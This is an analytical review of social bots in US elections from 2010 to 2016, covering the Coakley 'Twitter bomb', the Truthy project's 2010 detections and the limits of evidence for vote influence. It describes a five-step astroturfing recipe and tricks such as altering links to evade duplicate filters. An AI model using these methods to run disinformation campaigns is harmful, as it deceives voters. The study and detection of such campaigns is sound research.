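# Social Bots in US Elections, 2010 to 2016: What They Did and Whether They Influenced Votes

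## What social bots are and what a study of them can show

A social bot is a social media account that presents itself as a person but is run wholly or largely by software. It has a name and usually a photograph, and it posts, follows other accounts and repeats their messages. In January 2010, a small group of automated accounts on Twitter (now X) attacked Martha Coakley, the Democratic candidate in a special election for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) counts this among the first political uses of social bots. Researchers found more bots during that November's congressional elections and reported far larger numbers in 2016, when Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton for the presidency.

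There is a good deal of evidence about what social bots did, but it is much harder to determine whether they changed any votes. Much of the public argument since 2016 has treated evidence of activity as if it were evidence of influence.

The programs were mostly simple. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe typical social bots as scripts that post prepared messages, or copy other users' messages in a predictable way, and that cannot hold a conversation. Bots that use language models now can, so the findings from 2010 and 2016 concern an older, cruder kind of bot.

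### Bots, cyborgs, trolls and bought followers

The definition requires both automation and disguise, and many accounts have only one of them. The Twitter account @big_ben_clock tweets every hour in imitation of the London bell. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) gives it as the typical openly automated account, since it is run entirely by software and deceives nobody. News feeds that tweet a link to each new article are also openly automated.

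Like a social bot, a troll account has a false identity, but a person writes its posts, often for pay. The best-known employer of such people is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans around the 2016 election. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that journalists covering the agency used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably. The difference matters because a search for signs of automation can miss an account run by hand.

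A cyborg account is one that a person runs with the help of software. An early definition, from 2010, was "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", but nobody has settled how much software an account must use to qualify. It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers a person who schedules a few tweets for the morning, or a BBC account that tweets automatically while an editor checks it now and then.

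Selling followers is a separate trade, in which a seller keeps a stock of fake accounts and has them follow whoever pays. Yang and colleagues note that a few dollars can buy thousands of these followers, and that the fake accounts often follow one another so that none looks suspiciously unconnected. Even accounts that never post cause trouble for researchers, who commonly use follower counts to measure an account's audience.

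The case of Daniel Sobieski, a retired man in Chicago, shows how much the wording of a definition of "social bot" matters. The Washington Post profiled him in February 2017, in a story that the Daily Herald ran as *How a Chicago man posts hundreds of pro-Trump tweets each day*. Sobieski wrote his own posts and loaded them into scheduling programs, which sent them out in repeating loops. His two accounts together posted more than 1,000 tweets a day, some of them while he slept.

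The facts about Sobieski are undisputed, but whether his accounts count as bots depends on the definition. Ferrara, in *Bots, elections, and social media*, defines a bot as an account "predominantly controlled by software rather than a human user". Sobieski's accounts qualify if control means sending the posts, but not if it means writing them. *Exploring social bots* (2024) uses a broader definition, an account "automated enough to produce content and/or interact with other accounts", which his accounts probably meet. They would not qualify under a definition that requires disguise, since he is a real person airing his own opinions. The Post called him a cyborg, which seems right. But one research team that the Post cites counted "highly automated accounts", a category that includes both bots and cyborgs. A total of that kind would include Sobieski's accounts along with accounts that have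 no real person behind them.

Researchers often don't state which definition of "social bot" they are using. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, complain that papers in the field use "social bot", "bot" and "automated account" more or less interchangeably, although automation is only one of a social bot's defining features.

A high volume of posts doesn't prove that an account is a bot, either. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) identified 2,107 registered voters who accounted for 80% of the fake news that a panel of 664,391 voters shared during the 2020 election. Their output looked automated, but as far as the researchers could tell, they were repeatedly retweeting by hand.

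### How a message travelled on Twitter

Twitter users chose which accounts to follow, and the tweets from those accounts made up their feed, which Twitter called the timeline. Sobieski had 78,900 followers, so one of his tweets could appear in up to 78,900 feeds, while a tweet from a new account with no followers would appear in none.

Retweeting carried messages further than replying did. If Alice retweeted Bob, his tweet went to all her followers. If she replied to him, the reply was seen by Bob and, according to Twitter's 2014 help page *What are replies and mentions?*, by people who followed both of them. The example comes from Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, whose explanation differs only in leaving out these shared followers.

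A mention is a tweet that includes another user's name, marked with an @ sign, and a reply is one kind of mention. Twitter notified the person named, even if that person didn't follow the sender. Mustafaraj and Metaxas, who had earlier documented the attack on Coakley, explain in *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (2017) that a new bot has no followers, so nobody will read its tweets unless it addresses them to someone. The best people to address are those already tweeting about the subject. If one of them retweets the message, it reaches all of that person's followers.

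Hashtags also helped tweets reach people, but only people who searched for the hashtag. A hashtag is a word with a # in front of it that labels a tweet's topic, such as #gop for the Republican party.

Sobieski used all of this. He added #MAGA to reach Trump's supporters and ".@realDonaldTrump" hoping that Trump, or people who tracked messages to him, would notice. Starting with a full stop was a common trick, because a tweet that began with a username went only to people who followed both accounts. Any character before the @ avoided this limit.

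*Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2010) treats both retweets and mentions as signs that information flowed from one account to another, but it treats mentions as weaker evidence because the person mentioned may never notice. A count of a bot's mentions therefore measures what its operator attempted, and a count of retweets comes closer to measuring the result.

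### Why the evidence comes from Twitter

Outsiders could collect tweets through Twitter's API, an interface that lets other people's programs read from a service and post to it. In 2010, Ratkiewicz and colleagues at Indiana University were collecting a sample of 4 to 8 million tweets a day. Facebook offered nothing comparable. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, attribute this to its unwillingness to share data on individual accounts. In 2018, Gorwa and Guilbeault wrote that virtually all studies of bot activity had taken place on Twitter.

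Twitter's open API also made it easy to run bots there. Facebook, after years of fighting spam, controlled its API much more tightly. Gorwa and Guilbeault think that Facebook had far fewer automated accounts as a result, even in proportion to its size, and that its main problem was fake accounts run by people. So a percentage measured on one platform can't be assumed to hold for the other.

Journalists uncovered some of what happened on Facebook. Drawing on press reports, Mustafaraj and Metaxas describe how young people in Macedonia registered websites with names like TrumpVision365.com, created fake profiles, joined Facebook groups such as "Hispanics for Trump" and posted links to invented stories, which group members then shared. The young Macedonians did this for advertising money. The Coakley attackers had used much the same method on Twitter, where the two researchers happened to be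 collecting the tweets as they came in. Outsiders had no such record of the activity on Facebook.

Even large view counts from Facebook could be hard to interpret. Jonathan Albright, the media researcher who had singled out Sobieski's accounts, used Facebook's advertising tools to estimate that people had seen posts from Russian-linked pages more than a hundred million times. Critics replied that automated accounts might have produced some of those views, and that no one could tell how many came from actual Americans.

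The Twitter record is also incomplete. The company dismissed outside research, saying that its API did not reflect what users saw, but outsiders could not check this claim. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company ended free access to the API, which according to Yang and colleagues cancelled or suspended many research projects. That makes the older studies harder to repeat.

### Astroturfing, fake news and low-credibility sources

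Astroturfing means making a campaign by one person or organisation look like spontaneous public support. Ratkiewicz and colleagues distinguish it from spam by its purpose, since a spammer wants readers to click a link, while an astroturfer wants them to believe that many people already hold an opinion. Bots are useful for this because one operator can run many accounts that appear to belong to different people. People can also be paid to post the messages, and many of those who spread them are ordinary users deceived by the first few accounts.

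Mustafaraj and Metaxas define fake news as "lies presented as news", meaning false stories in a form that readers might mistake for real reporting. The definition is sensible, but applying it requires someone to check each story, and Shao and colleagues had 389,569 articles. They judged publishers instead, as is usual in large studies. They counted everything published by 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as routinely publishing false or misleading articles, and called these sites low-credibility sources.

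Classifying articles by site means that an accurate article on a listed site counts as low-credibility content, while a false one in a respectable newspaper does not. Shao and colleagues read a sample of articles from the listed sites and found that the vast majority were some type of misinformation, so the method seems acceptable for estimating totals, though it can't show that any particular link was false.

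### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that bots interfered in an election may mean any of these:

1. Bots were present in the discussion.
2. Bots posted a given share of the messages.
3. People passed the bots' messages on.
4. Voters saw the messages.
5. Votes changed.

The easiest claim to prove is that bots were present. Researchers need to find only one network of accounts that were created within minutes of each other and posted the same text at a pace no person could sustain. Such a finding doesn't show how widespread bots were.

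To measure how much of a discussion comes from bots, a researcher has to choose a set of messages and then decide whether each account behind them, or each account in a fair sample, is a bot. Detection software usually makes that decision, and it can be wrong. The result applies only to the messages collected, such as tweets with certain hashtags over five weeks. It also matters whether the researcher reports the share of accounts or the share of tweets, because some accounts tweet far more than others. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, followed 16,442 accounts of registered voters, and the median one tweeted 0.1 times a day. At that rate, it would take 10,000 voters to tweet as much as Sobieski's two accounts. Volume is also a poor guide to how many people bots reach. Ten thousand bots that only retweet one another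 may reach nobody, while a dozen may reach many people if one well-known journalist notices them.

To show that people passed on bots' messages, a study needs retweets and good reason to think that the retweeting accounts belong to people. Retweet data can understate bots' role because, as Shao and colleagues explain, Twitter links every retweet to the original tweet. If a bot retweets a politician and a person then retweets the message from the bot, the data records the person as retweeting the politician, with no link to the bot. Retweets can also overstate bots' role, since someone who retweeted a link from a bot might have found and shared the same article anyway.

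Exposure means that a post appeared in someone's feed, whether or not that person read it. Adding up the followers of everyone who retweeted a message overstates exposure among voters, because some of those followers are bots, foreigners, or people who no longer log in. Grinberg and colleagues got a better estimate by matching Twitter accounts to voter registration records and estimating each voter's feed from the tweets of the accounts that voter followed. Excluding the most extreme accounts, they found that the average voter had 204 potential exposures to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign. If people see about 5% of what their feeds contain, a figure the researchers took from earlier work, the average voter saw roughly 10 of them. These counts include fake news from both humans and bots, so the number from bots must be lower.

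To show that bots changed votes, a study needs to compare how people voted with how the same people would have voted without exposure to the bots. Comparing exposed voters with unexposed ones is a poor substitute, because the people who engaged most with fake news sources in 2016 were older, more conservative and more interested in political news than the rest. Many of them would presumably have voted for Trump whatever they saw on Twitter. Researchers have tried to deal with this by linking survey answers to the respondents' own feeds, as Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) did in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. Messages also may not persuade the people they reach. Nyhan (2018), in *Fake News and Bots May Be Worrisome*, points to a growing number of studies in which most forms of political persuasion had little effect.

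Sinan Aral and Dean Eckles, in proposals that MIT Sloan summarises, suggest that researchers catalogue exposure, match it to voting records, estimate its effect on behaviour and then work out its effect on the election result. The last step is necessary because changes in votes or turnout would produce a different winner only if enough of them favoured the same candidate in places where the margin was small.

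## The automated attack on Martha Coakley in January 2010

Martha Coakley was the attorney general of Massachusetts and the Democratic candidate for Ted Kennedy's former Senate seat. On 15 January 2010, four days before the election, nine new Twitter accounts sent hundreds of people a link to a website that accused her of discriminating against Catholics. Her Republican opponent, Scott Brown, won the election.

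Two computer scientists at Wellesley College in Massachusetts, Metaxas and Mustafaraj, were already saving tweets about the race when the attack happened. Otherwise it would probably have gone unnoticed. They published the first account of it in *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes* (2010) and wrote about it again in *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (2017).

The researchers became interested on 12 January, when the candidates' names appeared among Twitter's trending topics, its list of suddenly popular subjects. The names were trending because a new opinion poll had shown a much closer race. *Vocal Minority versus Silent Majority*, by Mustafaraj, Finn and colleagues, recounts that a Boston Globe poll two weeks before the election had put Coakley 15 points ahead, but a Rasmussen poll a week later put her ahead by only two. From 13 to 20 January, the researchers collected every tweet that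 contained "coakley" or "scott brown", a total of 234,697 tweets from 56,165 accounts.

### The attack in five steps

In the 2017 paper, Mustafaraj and Metaxas reduce the attackers' method to a recipe with five steps. In the Coakley case, the steps went as follows:

1. **Register a website.** Somebody registered coakleysaidit.com on 15 January. It carried video and audio of a speech by Coakley, out of context, to support the false claim that she opposed the employment of Catholics in emergency rooms. It also asked visitors to sign a petition, according to Science News.
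2. **Create anonymous accounts.** The nine accounts appeared on the same day, within 15 minutes of one another (Science News gives 13), under names such as @CoakleySaidWhat and @CoakleyAgainstU.
3. **Find people who are interested in the subject.** The accounts sent nothing for about four hours. Of the people they then wrote to, 96% had tweeted about the Senate race during those hours. The operator was evidently choosing targets by searching for keywords, which was already a common trick among spammers.
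4. **Send those people the link.** In 138 minutes, the accounts sent 929 replies to 573 users.
5. **Wait for them to pass it on.** Of the 573 users, 143 retweeted the message, or almost 25%.

Metaxas called this a Twitter bomb. In Wellesley College's *Computer Scientists Study False Information on Twitter* (2012), he defined it as creating many accounts and sending many unsolicited tweets to unsuspecting users in a short time. He expected such attacks in the last week of a campaign, when opponents have little time to debunk them.

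The evidence that software sent the tweets is indirect but strong. One person working by hand would have had to send a tweet every nine seconds for more than two hours. The accounts repeated more or less the same text. Twitter identified the tweets as automated and suspended all nine accounts. *Bogus Grass-Roots Politics on Twitter* (Kleiner, 2010) says that a script probably picked a user, a message and a link at random.

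The accounts hid who ran them, but they only loosely fit a definition of social bots that requires them to pass as people. The name @CoakleySaidWhat, for example, sounds more like a slogan than a person. At least one recipient, John Carney, then a journalist at CNBC, recognized the message he received as automated and retweeted it with the comment "Wow! Political Tweetbots!"

Suspending the accounts did not remove every copy of their message. Twitter users in 2010 could edit a tweet as they retweeted it, and the retweet survived even if Twitter deleted the original. Twitter later changed this, and a retweet now disappears along with the original. That makes a similar attack easier to stop, but Mustafaraj and Metaxas point out that it also destroys the evidence. A researcher who had not saved the tweets at the time could no longer trace the campaign to its source.

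The two researchers match each step of the recipe to what the young Macedonians did on Facebook in 2016. Apart from the platform, they see motive as the main difference, since the Coakley attackers wanted political influence and the Macedonians wanted advertising money. Facebook also made the third step easier, because its political groups had already gathered the kind of people the Coakley attackers had to search for.

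None of the five steps requires a bot. A person can register a website, open a few false accounts and post links by hand, and Mustafaraj and Metaxas mention no automation in the Macedonian case. Software made the fourth step faster and easier. In both cases, the message's wider spread depended on real people choosing to share it.

### The estimated audience of 61,732

The 929 tweets directly reached almost no one beyond the 573 users they were sent to, because they were replies from accounts without followers and contained no hashtags. Nearly everyone else who saw the message on Twitter must have seen it through one of the 143 users who retweeted it.

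Mustafaraj and Metaxas estimated from the retweeters' followers that this wider audience was 61,732 users, or about 430 for each retweeter. This counts everyone whose feed could have contained the message, and far fewer must have read it. If users saw about 5% of their feeds, the share that Grinberg and colleagues assumed for 2016, about 3,000 people saw the message this way. That is a rough guess, because feeds in 2010 may have been shorter and easier to read through.

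Some people did not see the message as the attackers intended. Carney deleted the link before retweeting, so his followers saw a joke about bots without the link to the website. Mustafaraj and Metaxas don't report how many of the other retweets were mocking or critical.

It is also unclear how many of the 61,732 could vote in Massachusetts. The race had drawn national attention, and Mustafaraj and colleagues note that the candidates' social media followers came from all over the United States. They also found that the heaviest tweeters formed two communities, one conservative and one progressive, whose members mostly retweeted their own side, so an attack on Coakley probably circulated mainly among people who already opposed her.

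Journalists soon reported the estimate with more certainty. Kleiner, writing for MIT Technology Review in November 2010, reported that the messages "reached 61,732 users". Science News was more careful in 2012, writing of "potentially reaching more than 60,000 people", although its opening paragraph stated without qualification that the attack reached tens of thousands. The worst version was Lever (2012), *'Twitter bombs' may deliver late election surprise*, published by the news agency AFP two days before the 2012 presidential election. It stated that the attackers had produced 1,000 tweets and that these "ended up being retweeted 60,000 times".

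The figure of 60,000 retweets cannot be right. Science News reports that only 1,112 tweets in the researchers' collection contained the website's address. If the attackers' own 929 are among them, everyone else sent 183. Sixty thousand retweets would also have made up about a quarter of everything the researchers collected about the race. The mistake also changes what the number means, because people choose to retweet, and 60,000 retweets would suggest a large popular response. Only 143 people responded to the attack, and at least one of them was making fun of it.

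### The manipulation of Google's results

Follower counts leave out anyone who saw the message through a search engine. In December 2009, a month before the election, Google (2009) announced that it would add real-time posts from Twitter, Facebook and other services to its search results. Microsoft's Bing had already done something similar. Google placed these posts near the top of the first page and chose them largely by how recent they were.

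This gave campaigners a reason to keep posting the same tweet, because each new copy might appear to anyone who searched for the candidate's name. The repetition would have annoyed their own followers, but the intended audience was people searching Google and Bing. Mustafaraj and Metaxas call the result a "Twitter-enabled Google Bomb". A Google bomb is an organised effort to push a page up the search results, as when pranksters made a search for "miserable failure" bring up George W. Bush's website.

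The researchers attribute the repetition to "real users or bots", and enough real users were willing to do it. Mustafaraj and colleagues found one account that sent 115 tweets urging people to join Brown's Facebook page. In their collection, 574 accounts tweeted about the race at least 50 times each and together sent 69,279 tweets, almost 30% of the total. The nine attacking accounts sent about 100 tweets each, which would put them in this group, but their tweets would make up little more than 1% of the group's output.

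Other researchers nevertheless credited the nine accounts with manipulating Google's search results. According to Ratkiewicz and colleagues, the targeted users retweeted the link so quickly that Google's real-time search detected it, which pushed the website to the top of the results for "martha coakley".

The published evidence doesn't support this version. Mustafaraj and Metaxas reproduce a screenshot, dated 12 January, of Google's results for Coakley with hostile tweets among them. The nine accounts and the website did not exist until 15 January. The screenshot's date is probably not a misprint, because the researchers started collecting tweets on 13 January and say they did so after noticing signs of foul play. Kleiner's summary of the 2010 paper also distinguishes the many accounts that repeated negative tweets, apparently to influence Google, from the nine accounts that sent replies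 in the hope of retweets.

Ratkiewicz and colleagues most likely merged the two findings. The term "Twitter bomb" is easy to confuse because they use it for the rise in Google's results, while Mustafaraj and Metaxas use it for the burst of replies.

The nine accounts may still have affected Google's search results. In a passage of their 2010 paper that they quote in the sequel, Mustafaraj and Metaxas report experiments in which Google left out tweets from accounts that looked like spammers but showed ordinary users' retweets of the same spam. Some of the 143 retweets could therefore have appeared to people searching for Coakley. That would be a much smaller effect than moving the website to the top of the page, and there is no estimate of how many people might have seen the retweets.

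Google dropped the feature for a few years after deciding that anonymous accounts should not appear so prominently. By 2017, a search for a politician showed the politician's own tweets instead of other people's tweets about them.

### Who was behind the accounts

According to Science News, the researchers discovered well after the election that the registered owner of coakleysaidit.com was the American Future Fund, a Republican-leaning group from Iowa, but could not connect the tweets to any individual.

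The registration is direct evidence of who ran the website but only indirect evidence of who ran the accounts. Still, an unconnected person is unlikely to have run them, because they would have had to find the website on the day it was registered, create nine accounts to promote it and start tweeting a few hours later. The American Future Fund, or someone working for it, is by far the most likely to have been responsible.

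Later writers drop the distinction. Lever states as fact that the campaign came from a conservative group in Iowa. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012) attributes it to "a Republican group", which readers could easily take to mean the party or Brown's own campaign. Neither Science News nor the 2017 paper links Brown's campaign to the accounts.

### The attack and the election result

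Brown won 51.9% to 47.1%, according to Driving Forward's *A Social Media Scorecard* (2010). About 2.25 million people voted, so his 4.8-point lead was more than 100,000 votes.

The estimated Twitter audience of 61,732 people was smaller than Brown's margin of victory. Even if all of them had been Coakley supporters in Massachusetts, and the message had persuaded every one of them to stay at home, Brown would have won without the attack. Persuading a Coakley supporter to vote for Brown would have had twice the effect, because it takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. But to decide the election that way, a few retweets would have had to convert more than 50,000 people, over 80% of the estimated audience, which is not credible.

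The timing supports the same conclusion. Coakley had lost most of her lead by the time of the Rasmussen poll, which came out before the accounts existed. Some of the apparent fall may reflect differences between the two polling companies, but the race was clearly close before the first of the 929 tweets. The tweets may have appeared in Google's results, which makes the size of their audience somewhat uncertain, but those appearances would have had to reach a very large number of voters in four days to change this conclusion.

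A smaller effect is possible, but the data can't confirm it or rule it out. The researchers had tweets and follower counts, but they did not know which recipients lived in Massachusetts or how any of them voted. They also had no comparable group of voters who had not received the message. Metaxas told Lever, "I cannot tell if it made a measurable difference in the election", but thought that such an attack could matter in a race decided by a few hundred or a few thousand votes.

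Bernardo Huberman, who studied social computing at HP Labs, was more sceptical. He told Kleiner that influencing opinion requires reaching millions of people, and cited his research on films, in which studios' own Twitter campaigns had achieved little compared with honest public opinion. The comparison seems loose, since a film needs a mass audience to succeed, while a few thousand voters can decide a close state election. Filippo Menczer, who began the Truthy project to look for similar campaigns after hearing about the Coakley case, thought that such tweets might encourage sympathetic readers to vote or discourage opponents from voting, and pointed out that they cost almost nothing. The low cost explains why someone would try this without good evidence that it works, and why researchers had reason to expect more attempts in that November's congressional elections.

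## Bot networks found during the 2010 midterm elections

Filippo Menczer's group at Indiana University began collecting tweets for its Truthy project on 14 September 2010, seven weeks before the midterm elections. The group wanted software that would pick out campaigns like the Coakley attack from Americans' political tweets. The name comes from "truthiness", the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for believing something because it feels right, regardless of the facts.

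Before election day, the group found several sets of accounts that posed as independent supporters of a cause. The evidence that one person controlled several accounts is generally stronger than the evidence that software ran them.

### How Truthy worked

Twitter gave the researchers a sample of its traffic and sold the full stream to customers. By 27 October, the sample contained about 305 million tweets on all subjects. *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2011) describes how Truthy reduced these to 600,000.

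A filter first selected tweets that contained at least one of roughly 2,500 keywords. The keywords included the names and Twitter usernames of all candidates for federal office, as well as 100 hashtags that people often used alongside #tcot or #p2, the main conservative and progressive hashtags. Only 1.2 million tweets passed the filter.

The software then looked for memes, the group's term for anything in a tweet that could mark a topic: a hashtag, a link, a username or the wording of the tweet itself. It stored a tweet only if one of its memes appeared in the sample at least about five times an hour. Ratkiewicz and colleagues chose this low threshold because a meme that appeared five times in the sample had probably appeared many more times on Twitter as a whole.

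For each meme, Truthy drew a network with a point for every account that had tweeted it. An arrow ran from Alice to Bob if Bob retweeted Alice or if Alice mentioned Bob, and the arrow grew heavier with each repeat. The average weight of the arrows was the best single clue to a suspicious meme, because heavy arrows meant that the same few accounts were repeatedly retweeting or mentioning one another.

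The number of starting points, meaning tweets that contain the meme but are not retweets, was a less straightforward clue. The researchers expected genuine topics to have more of them, since many people react independently to the same news. But suspicious memes often had many starting points too, with few arrows between them, as one would expect if several bots posted the same message and nobody passed it on.

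Truthy also had a public website where visitors could view the networks and click a button to mark a meme as suspicious. The group received only 304 clicks, mostly on memes that were already popular, so the button helped little. Direct tips from Twitter users were more useful, and one led to the group's best-known case.

### The attack on Chris Coons

In Delaware's US Senate race, the Democrat Chris Coons ran against the Republican Christine O'Donnell. A Twitter user noticed a handful of tweets attacking Coons, including one that read "How Chris Coons budget works- uses tax $ 2 attend dinners and fashion shows", and told the Indiana researchers. They found that the messages had first been posted by about ten accounts, which had sent thousands of tweets linking to articles on freedomist.com.

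The accounts varied the hashtags and added meaningless characters to the end of each link so that Twitter would not recognise the tweets as duplicates. Link-shortening services often ignored the added characters, so every version opened the same page, but a filter that searched for identical links would miss the repetition. The varied hashtags also put the tweets in front of different groups of readers.

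The altered links were also a problem for Truthy, and the researchers list them among the forms of deception they could not have discovered from the shape of the network alone. The person who sent the tip therefore deserves much of the credit for this discovery, which people often describe as a success for the software.

The accounts also mentioned the same few popular users. The idea was that someone would be more likely to believe and retweet a story if they received it from several apparently unconnected people. The researchers give no figures on how often the popular users responded.

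Two local blogs describe how the campaign looked from Delaware. Their writers were hostile to O'Donnell but followed the conversation as it happened. *Yes, Delaware, There Is A Tea Party Twitter Bot Network* (2010) recounts how political tweets from outside the state overran #netde, a hashtag that Delaware residents had set up for local news and events. Nearly identical tweets reappeared every day or so, even after others had refuted their claims. When other users challenged the accounts retweeting these messages, most didn't reply, but a few answered as real people. So some of the apparent bot activity probably came from O'Donnell's human supporters.

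Flooding the #netde hashtag may have been a good way to reach Delaware voters, but not necessarily to persuade them. Delaware Liberal's *The O'Donnell Machine* (2010) describes the accounts as "a real annoyance" and ultimately mostly a nuisance.

The same post quotes Bruno Gonçalves, one of the Indiana researchers, as saying that each bot had hundreds or even thousands of followers who retweeted its messages. That would give the network a large advantage over the Coakley accounts, which had no followers. But the group never published how many retweets there were, or how many came from people outside the network.

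#### Evidence of automation and ownership

The researchers call the ten accounts bots but don't explain how they determined that software ran them. Automation is likely, since writing thousands of near-identical tweets and giving each link a different ending would be tedious by hand but easy to script. However, the names the researchers published, such as @krossnews and @BethlehemTweets, sound more like news feeds than people. If social bots must pass as people, it is debatable whether these accounts qualify, as it is with the Coakley accounts.

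The evidence of who owned the accounts is more direct. According to the main paper, most of them led back to the person who ran freedomist.com. *Truthy* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2011), a shorter paper about the Truthy website, says "many" instead of "most" and mentions only freedomist.com, not the person who ran it. Both versions suggest that one operator was using the accounts to promote a website.

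Neither paper connects this operator to O'Donnell's campaign. The blogger who wrote about #netde does, writing that the bot network "is the Christine O'Donnell campaign". The blogger's evidence is that O'Donnell had named freedomist.com as her source for some claims in a televised debate. That would show that her campaign read the site, but not that it ran or paid for the bots. Kleiner opened his article with a similarly unsupported claim, that the researchers had evidence that "political campaigns and special-interest groups" were using scores of fake accounts. The researchers did not identify a campaign as the operator in any of the cases they published.

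Coons won the election. The attack may still have cost him some votes, but nobody tried to measure this.

Twitter shut down two more bot networks after Truthy detected them. The accounts in one network posted passages copied from news agencies between their tweets with links, so that each account looked like an ordinary user interested in the news. The researchers don't report which candidates these two networks supported, if any.

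### @PeaceKaren_25 and @HopeMarie_25

Somebody created two accounts, @PeaceKaren_25 and @HopeMarie_25, within ten minutes of each other. In about four months, @PeaceKaren_25 posted more than 10,000 tweets, almost all in support of Republican candidates. @HopeMarie_25 retweeted all of them and posted no original tweets. Both accounts promoted gopleader.gov, the website of John Boehner, who led the Republicans in the House of Representatives. Neither account contained any information about its owner, and Twitter suspended them both.

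The accounts were almost certainly under shared control and probably automated. More than 10,000 tweets in four months is roughly 80 a day, which a determined person could post by hand. The behaviour of @HopeMarie_25 is much harder to explain without software, because few people would retweet another user 10,000 times without missing a tweet or adding a remark. This evidence is still only behavioural, and people at the time described it cautiously. *Truthy finds deceptive political tweets* (Giles, 2010) calls the accounts "apparently automated". Science News reports that Menczer suspected they were bots, while pointing out that some people also use the word for duplicate accounts run by one person.

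Kleiner counts 20,000 tweets from the two accounts, but about half of them must have been one account's copies of the other's. The tweets reached the first page of Google's results for a time, but only for the search term "gopleader", and people who searched for that were presumably already looking for Boehner's website.

### The two #ampat accounts

Many conservatives used the hashtag #ampat, short for "American Patriots". The researchers found that two accounts, @CSteven and @CStevenTucker, caused its bursts of activity. One user controlled both accounts and posted the same tweets from each, more than 41,000 in total. The researchers thought he was trying to make it look as if more people were tweeting about the same subjects.

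The papers contain no evidence that software posted these tweets, and the researchers don't call the accounts bots. Free Beacon's *Truthy, Explained* (2014) identifies the owner as C. Steven Tucker, a health insurance broker. One of the accounts used his name, so a reader who saw both usernames could easily have guessed that they belonged to the same man. The case doesn't belong in a count of social bots, though posting everything twice may have been misleading.

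The Free Beacon, a conservative website, complained that Truthy had got Tucker's accounts suspended for nearly a month and that the researchers had no examples of liberal accounts being suspended in the same way. The Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research, where Menczer's group worked, replied in *The Truth about Truthy* (2014), denying that the project targeted conservatives or terminated accounts. It compared its method to recognising spam, since an email sent to a million addresses at once is probably spam, whatever its content.

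Twitter decided to suspend the accounts, although the group's findings and the press coverage of them probably prompted some of the suspensions. The complaint about one-sided examples is harder to dismiss. The center emphasised that its software processed posts without human judgment, but the 2010 findings relied heavily on people. Twitter users sent tips, and the researchers decided by hand which memes were suspicious before training the software to recognise more. Every partisan case they described in detail favoured Republicans, which could reflect who was sending tips that autumn as well as who was running fake accounts. These few cases do not establish that only Republicans' supporters used such methods.

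### The claim of 96% accuracy

The group also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to separate suspicious memes from legitimate ones. They reported an accuracy of more than 96%, but the underlying numbers are less impressive.

The researchers and a few volunteers first labelled a random selection of political memes and found 231 legitimate and 21 suspicious. Because 21 examples were too few to learn from, they trained an early version of the classifier and labelled more memes that it rated as suspicious. This gave them 61 suspicious memes and 305 legitimate ones. They then repeatedly trained the classifier on nine tenths of the memes and tested it on the remaining tenth, until every meme had been tested.

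They ran this test on the memes as labelled, and again after resampling them to make the two groups closer in size:

| | As labelled | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious memes caught | 45 | 165 |
| Suspicious memes missed | 16 | 6 |
| Legitimate memes wrongly flagged | 11 | 7 |
| Legitimate memes correctly passed | 294 | 188 |
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 96.4% |

The 96% comes from the rebalanced test, which contains 171 suspicious memes. The reviewers had labelled only 61 memes as suspicious, so most of the 171 must be repeats. The researchers don't mention any step to keep copies of the same meme from appearing in both the training examples and the test, so the classifier may have been tested partly on memes it was trained on. The results without rebalancing are more trustworthy.

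In those results, 45 of the 56 memes the classifier flagged were suspicious, a precision of 80%. It caught 45 of the 61 suspicious memes, a recall of 74%. Accuracy was higher than both figures only because most of the memes were legitimate. A program that labeled every meme legitimate would catch no suspicious ones and still be right about 305 of the 366, or 83%.

In the worst case, the classifier missed 16 of the 61 suspicious memes, which is a false negative rate of 26% as the term is normally defined. The paper reports 4% because it divides the 16 missed memes by all 366 memes.

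Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because suspicious memes made up 17% of the labelled set but only 8% of the random selection. At 8%, with the same error rates, about 65% of the flagged memes would be suspicious. This estimate may be slightly too low, since many of the legitimate memes in the test had been misclassified by the early version and so were harder than average. Even at 65%, the classifier would be useful for listing memes for people to check, but not reliable enough to justify suspending accounts without that check.

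The classifier labels topics rather than accounts, which is a more basic limit on using these numbers to study bots. The reviewers marked a meme as suspicious if many of the accounts tweeting it seemed to be misleading people. They looked for accounts that resembled robots, false identities run by a person, and groups that only followed or retweeted one another. A suspicious meme could therefore involve no automation, and it could also involve many honest users, as #ampat did.

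For the same reason, the 21 suspicious memes in the random selection don't mean that bots produced 8% of political tweets, a share the study doesn't estimate. The reviewers labeled a meme "suspicious" if it looked suspicious to them, and they had no independent way to find out who was behind most of the accounts.

### How far the campaigns spread

Ratkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that few of the suspicious memes grew explosively, as truly viral ones do. They think this made the memes easier to classify. Many were failed attempts to get retweets, and their networks consisted of a few isolated accounts, which are easy to tell apart from a real conversation.

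This is some evidence that political bots in 2010 usually failed to attract much attention. However, the method was better at finding failures than successes. The researchers warn that once enough real people pass a message on, its network looks the same as that of a genuine topic, so Truthy might have missed campaigns that succeeded quickly. The finding that few campaigns spread widely therefore applies only to the campaigns Truthy caught.

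### Mitt Romney's new followers in 2012

The best-known suspicion of fake accounts in the 2012 presidential election was about the Republican candidate Mitt Romney's Twitter followers rather than about messages. According to Nextgov's *Probability that Romney's new followers are normal tweeters* (2012), Romney usually gained 2,000 to 5,000 followers a day. In July 2012, he gained 141,000 in two days.

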